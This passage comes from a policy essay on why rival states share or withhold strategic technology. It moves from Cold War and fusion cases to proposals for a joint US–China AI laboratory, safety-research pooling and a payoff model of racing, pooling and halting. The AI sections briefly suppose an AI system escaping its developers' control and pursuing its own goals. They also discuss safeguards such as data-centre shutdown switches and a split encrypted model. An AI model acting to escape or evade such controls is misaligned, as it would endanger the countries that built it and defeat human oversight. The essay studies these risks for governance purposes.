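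Those three technologies differed in both strategic value and separability, so it is hard to say which property mattered more. Warhead safety technology helps distinguish their effects because it was meant to prevent accidents but was difficult to separate from weapon design. American officials kept it out of the exchanges with China. Separability therefore seems to matter even when a technology's purpose is harmless, though the officials' distrust of China may also explain their decision.

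Rivals pooled magnetic fusion but not inertial fusion, though both needed large machines and a long wait. This is evidence against cost and distance from practical use as the main causes of pooling. The comparison is imperfect, because the giant laser at Livermore cost about $3.5 billion, far less than ITER, and its value to the weapons programme gave the United States a reason to pay for it alone.

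The American choice of Russia over China as a space station partner is less useful for telling the explanations apart, because relative gains, domestic politics and symbolism are all consistent with it. It is also weaker evidence about cost than it seems, because by 2011 the partners had almost finished building the station and had little need for another contributor.

The German and Soviet bases are the strongest evidence against Hoffmann's argument, because they were at the centre of high politics. Snidal's argument about third countries predicts this kind of partnership.

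Snidal's and Powell's versions of the relative-gains argument, together with separability, explain most of the cases in the table. Cost and symbolism mainly explain why a particular project began when it did.

### How far to trust the pattern

The table has only two cases, from 1946 and 1986, in which one clear rival offered to share something of very high strategic value with another. Both offers failed, but if such offers succeeded half the time, two failures in a row would still happen one time in four.

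The choice of cases may also exaggerate the pattern. People remember the space station because rivals building it was surprising, and the Baruch Plan because so much depended on it. They pay less attention to dull cooperation, such as the agreements on medical research and environmental protection that American and Soviet officials signed on a single day in May 1972. Including more projects like these would strengthen the association between low strategic value and pooling, though any secret military projects that remain undiscovered might weaken it.

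Vaynman and Volpe use a better method. They set rules for what counted as a weapons technology and then studied every one that qualified, including those that produced no agreement. A similar study of pooling would list the important technologies of each period for every pair of rivals and record which ones they developed together. Rivals probably did not pool most of these technologies, whether strategic or harmless. The study would test whether they pooled the strategic ones less often, which cannot be determined from fourteen selected agreements.

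Judging a technology by hindsight rather than by what people expected of it can change whether a case in the table supports the claim. The Strategic Defense Initiative supports it if we use what both leaders expected in 1986. But the program had little strategic value judged by what it achieved, so Gorbachev's refusal would look like a case of rivals failing to share something harmless. Fusion, by contrast, could count against the claim if judged by expectations. Someone who took the early hopes for it seriously could rate its strategic value as high as steel's, which would make the joint reactor design the best counterexample in the set.

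Sharing may also help cause low strategic value, as well as result from it. CERN has to publish its results, so no member can gain a lasting lead from them. After 1958, openness had a similar effect on magnetic fusion, because the West could copy the Soviet tokamak. By the time governments discussed a joint reactor, no country had a secret lead to protect. If governments had kept the field classified, one country might have pulled ahead, and fusion might now look like a technology that rivals never share.

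This is only part of the explanation, because the governments opened the field when none of them had a clear lead. They were more willing to open it because they expected little advantage over one another, and doing so then made an advantage harder to gain.

### Rule, tendency or by-product

Rival states tend to pool only technologies of low strategic value, but this is largely a by-product of other causes. High strategic value discourages pooling indirectly. It usually leaves rivals with no joint gain from sharing, because much of the value of a decisive technology lies in the other side not having it. It also means that mistakes about secrecy do more damage. States that did gain from sharing because they faced a common enemy have shared tanks, steel and part of an atomic bomb programme with partners they did not fully trust. Rivals have also worked together within metres of a live nuclear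 weapon when engineers could separate a safe part from a dangerous one.

No case here clearly breaks the pattern, although the German and Soviet bases come close. Two failed offers are too few to establish that rivals never share a decisive technology.

The weak form is better supported, but when rivals have shared strategic technology deeply, the special condition most often present has been a common enemy. A common danger has been much less effective at producing such sharing. In 1946 and 1986 the danger was a war between the two partners, so each could also protect itself by getting ahead of the other.

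## Whether fear of catastrophe could lead rivals to build AI together

Getting ahead of a rival offers little protection against an AI system that escapes its developers' control, because the system could also harm the country that built it. Whether fear of such a system would lead the United States and China to build AI together depends on how much safer a joint project would be and what else they could do about the danger.

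### What Washington and Beijing share in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments talk about AI but do not develop it together. The science agreement they renewed in December 2024 leaves AI out. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two countries first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks devoted to it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

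Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for that autumn as the first on AI under Trump's administration. Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a short agreement. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), makes the same commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted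 that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to take a further step by exchanging their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

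Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejects global AI regulation, while Xi calls for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

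The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on advanced American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with some exceptions for American companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

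Exchanging testing practices would be the shallowest form of pooling, and the governments have agreed on nothing deeper. The dialogue and the incident channel are means of communication, like the nuclear hotline, and the promises about weapons limit what each country does with its own AI. The American government regards AI as strategic. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

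### The case for a joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to go straight to the deepest level of pooling because they think the race itself is dangerous. Its winner might gain complete military dominance, so a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack while it still could. If both countries obtained the most powerful systems at the same time, the balance of power would not change.

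Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI has many uses besides weapons. When the United States and Russia agreed to limit nuclear missiles, each could spend the money it saved on something more useful. A country that gave up frontier AI would also lose new medicines, inventions and a great deal of wealth.

Their alternative relies on AI models costing almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gave its rival every new model, the rival would catch up at once. But neither side could trust a simple promise to share, because the leader might hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world, so that a country with access to its models could be sure of being at the frontier.

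The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. It would train one base model and then adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. Each country would also get about half of the computing power for running the models, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies as its rival would be far stronger even if the models were identical.

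The proposal avoids one obstacle that stopped rivals from pooling weapons, because a shared AI model, unlike a shared bomb, could still cure diseases and raise output in both countries.

Enforcement is harder. The laboratory's researchers would learn how to build the best model in the world, and either government could use that knowledge in a secret programme, which would need only a modest improvement on the shared model to pull ahead. To prevent this, each country would have to check that the other was not training large models elsewhere. The joint laboratory would therefore need much the same inspections as a ban on frontier AI.

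Dividing computing power equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would also be a large concession by the United States, which would give up an advantage it is working to extend. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. Bessent thought that China's own chips were probably many years behind.

### Projects that would begin without China

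Other designs avoid this difficulty by starting with American allies. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the American-led satellite network. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking.

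The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and members would stop training frontier models outside it.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept its membership. He encourages China to join later, and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But later members, including companies, could together buy only 23% of the shares. Even if China bought all of those shares, it could not block a major decision by itself.

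Under MacAskill's proposal, China could also stay outside the project. If it stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a small share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, members would shut it out of trade in AI. China would have to give up its own programme and then rely on the members to keep their promises. Gorbachev refused a similar bargain over missile defence.

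The safeguards in MacAskill's design show how much trust it requires even among allies. He worries that the United States might seize the project once it had built AGI. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. China has more reason than Canada or Japan to fear an American seizure, but as a later member it would have no access to the switches and hold no part of the model.

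MacAskill only tentatively thinks that such a project is feasible and desirable. He acknowledges that a UN-led project would be more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. But he expects the Security Council to make a UN project prone to stalemate.

Belfield also puts allies first. His partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He would put pressure on outsiders by allowing chip exports only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI an international agency had certified. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear product on an international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

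This pressure would weaken if China learned to make its own advanced chips, or if better methods reduced the number of chips a frontier model needs. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling in the second case. The American controls give China a strong reason to try both. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips.

Both designs follow the usual pattern, in which governments share strategic technology with allies. They might make AI safer by ending competition among Western companies, but to the Chinese government, an American-led monopoly on frontier AI would look much like losing the race.

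### Safety research that rivals could share

The United States and China could also pool safety research while building their AI systems separately, as nuclear rivals did with locks and measuring instruments. Bucknall and colleagues asked where this would be least risky. They looked for four dangers:

- The research might make AI more powerful everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than its partner.
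- It might reveal secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It might give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

The first danger is hard to avoid with AI because safety and capability often improve together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train it to give answers that people prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it more useful. A lock on a nuclear weapon, by contrast, does not make the weapon more powerful.

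Bucknall and colleagues compared four research areas and judged two of them easier for rivals to share. One is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. For example, a method of proving how much computing power a company used to train a model probably would not help anyone train a better one. Partners can also limit a check to facts they have agreed to disclose. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with approved cameras of limited resolution.

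Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owner protects it, and a partner might build a hidden flaw into a shared method so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Working jointly also helps, since each country is more likely to trust a method it helped to design.

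The other promising area is shared protocols, such as common safety standards and rules for reporting accidents. These mostly contain what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. One suggestion is a common definition of an AI incident, which Berkowitz noticed was missing from the September agreement. Without one, the two governments could disagree about whether an event should have led to a warning.

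Bucknall and colleagues think shared infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. A partner could also use computers it receives for safety experiments to train dangerous systems, and shared software could contain hidden flaws. Joint evaluation of models is also difficult, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon requires considerable knowledge of such weapons, which a government would not want to share with its rival.

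The exchange Bessent described could fall on either side of this line. General advice on organising tests resembles a protocol, and the two countries could share it fairly safely. The questions in a weapons test, or a particular model's answers, would be much more sensitive.

### A model of racing, pooling and halting

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps show when the danger of catastrophe would favour a joint project. Two countries, a leader and a follower, want to build a very powerful AI. The prize is worth 100, but if a catastrophe occurs, neither country gets it and each loses 1,000. The leader has a 0.8 chance of winning a race, while in a joint project the countries split the prize equally.

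If r is the risk of catastrophe in a race and j is the risk in a joint project, the leader's expected results are:

Racing = (1 − r) × 80 − r × 1,000

Pooling = (1 − j) × 50 − j × 1,000

The follower expects the same from pooling, but its formula for racing uses 20 instead of 80. A halt that both sides can verify is worth 0 to each, since neither wins the prize or suffers the catastrophe.

| Risk in a race | Risk in a joint project | Leader races | Follower races | Either pools | Verified halt | Best for the leader |
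|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 69.2 | 9.8 | 44.75 | 0 | Racing |
| 10% | 2% | −28 | −82 | 29 | 0 | Pooling |
| 10% | 8% | −28 | −82 | −34 | 0 | Halting |

When the danger is small, the leader prefers to race even though pooling would halve the risk. A joint project with no risk would still give it a payoff of only 50, less than it expects from racing. The leader would accept an equal share of a perfectly safe project only if the risk in a race were at least about 2.8%.

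Greater danger makes pooling attractive only if the joint project avoids most of it. When a race carries a 10% risk, the leader prefers the joint project to racing only if the project's risk is below about 7.4%, and prefers it to a halt only if that risk is below about 4.8%. In the third row, the joint project is slightly safer than the race, but the leader would still do better to race than to pool, and would do best to halt.

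In the first row, losing the race does no harm beyond missing the prize. If losing also did 100 units of harm, because the winner could dominate the loser, the leader's result from racing would fall from 69.2 to 49.4, which is still slightly better than pooling. If the harm exceeds about 123, the leader prefers to pool. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore favour a joint project too, provided the leader believes that the project would stop the rival from pulling ahead.

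Whether rivals pool also depends on the size of the lead. If each country had an even chance of winning, racing in the first row would be worth 39.5 and both would pool, even at a risk of 1%. The leader prefers to race once its chance of winning exceeds about 55%. An alliance that improved the American chance of winning would therefore make pooling with China less attractive to the United States.

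An unequal split could make pooling worthwhile for both countries in the first row. If the leader took 80% of the prize, its expected payoff would be 74.6 and the follower's would be 14.9, both higher than from racing. But a follower that worried about relative gains might refuse to accept permanent inferiority. Goldstein and Salib's plan also depends on a roughly equal division.

In every row the follower does better by pooling than by racing, so under the model the weaker country should be keener to pool. But during the Cold War, the United States was ahead when it proposed to share atomic energy and missile defence, and the Soviet Union refused. The model assumes that the partners will share the prize as promised, which Stalin and Gorbachev had good reason to doubt.

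It also treats a halt as permanent, but governments might stop only until they had made AI safer. Suppose a pause cut the risk in the second row's race to 1%, and the delay reduced the prize from 100 to 90. The leader would then expect about 61 from pausing and racing later, more than twice the 29 it would get by pooling now. The follower would expect only about 8 and would still rather pool. A leader that feared a catastrophe might therefore offer a temporary halt instead of a joint project.

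Finally, the two governments might disagree about the risk. If the leader thought it was 1% and the follower thought it was 10%, they would look to different rows of the table. The danger is a reason to build AI jointly only if both believe that the joint project would be much safer than a race, and if a halt is impossible to verify or would mean giving up too much.

### Whether a joint project would be much safer

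Goldstein and Salib have a plausible reason to expect a joint laboratory to improve safety greatly. Countries in a race may cut back on safety work for fear of falling behind, while a joint laboratory could take its time and use the best safety methods from both countries. MacAskill similarly hopes that a monopoly would let its developers slow down or stop at the most dangerous moments, when even a few months might be valuable.

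But pooling money, chips and talent could also bring the danger sooner. Goldstein and Salib want the laboratory to have the world's largest stock of computing power. MacAskill would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place. He accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks greater control over it would justify this. He also warns that a bureaucratic project might be incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. If either country kept a secret programme as insurance, the joint laboratory would again be under pressure to race to stay ahead.

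The third row of the table may therefore be closer to the truth than the second. Nobody has run a project of this kind, so there is little evidence for the estimate that matters most to the choice.

A joint AI project might be easy to leave because AI models are easy to copy. Unlike a partner in the space station, a country that left a joint laboratory could continue alone, with a copy of the model and engineers who knew how to improve it. MacAskill's plan to divide an encrypted model among the founders would make them somewhat dependent on each other, since no country could use it alone, but Goldstein and Salib's plan to give each country its own version would not.

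AI is hard to divide into parts that are safe to share and parts that are not, because the same model might do scientific research, run a business and help plan an attack. ITER's members, by contrast, could share an experiment and leave commercial power stations for later. Once a government had its own version of a shared model, it could train it further for military use without telling its partner. A joint AI project would therefore pool technology much more central to each country's power than fusion research or a docking mechanism.

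### AI as a common enemy

Some rivals and former enemies have pooled strategic technology because they feared someone else more. Goldstein and Salib suggest that fear of AI could have the same effect. They recall that in 1985 Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries would unite against an alien invasion, and Gorbachev agreed they would. They compare powerful AI to the aliens because it might be hard to control and might pursue its own goals.

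The comparison has a weakness, because the United States and China would be creating their common enemy themselves. Poland and France existed regardless of what Germany and the Soviet Union agreed, but the United States and China could avoid a dangerous AI by not building it, at least if they could stop everyone else from doing so. This kind of enemy therefore gives them a reason to halt development together before it gives them a reason to collaborate on it.

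A joint project has little advantage over a halt in verification, because both work only if each country knows that the other is not secretly training a better model. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods of verifying how AI chips are used as at an early stage, and such methods would have to withstand physical tampering. If the two countries could not verify a halt, they also could not be sure that a joint laboratory had ended the race between them. If they could verify a halt, it would expose fewer secrets than a joint laboratory, because their engineers would not have to teach each other anything.

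The case for a joint project is stronger if other developers would keep building AI during a halt. The United States and China might then need a powerful AI of their own for protection, and each would gain relative to third countries by working together. They might also decide that the benefits of AI were too great to postpone. In either case, a joint project would make sense only if it were much safer than whatever the two countries would build separately.

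The American government does not yet treat AI itself as the main threat. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models against computer networks, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi has called for cooperation on safety, as a follower in the model would. China may fear catastrophe, hope to slow a rival that is ahead, or both.

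A serious accident might change these views, especially if an AI system harmed the country that built it. The other government could hear of it early through the incident channel. But that government might conclude that its rival had been careless and that its own engineers would do better, which would give it another reason to stay ahead.
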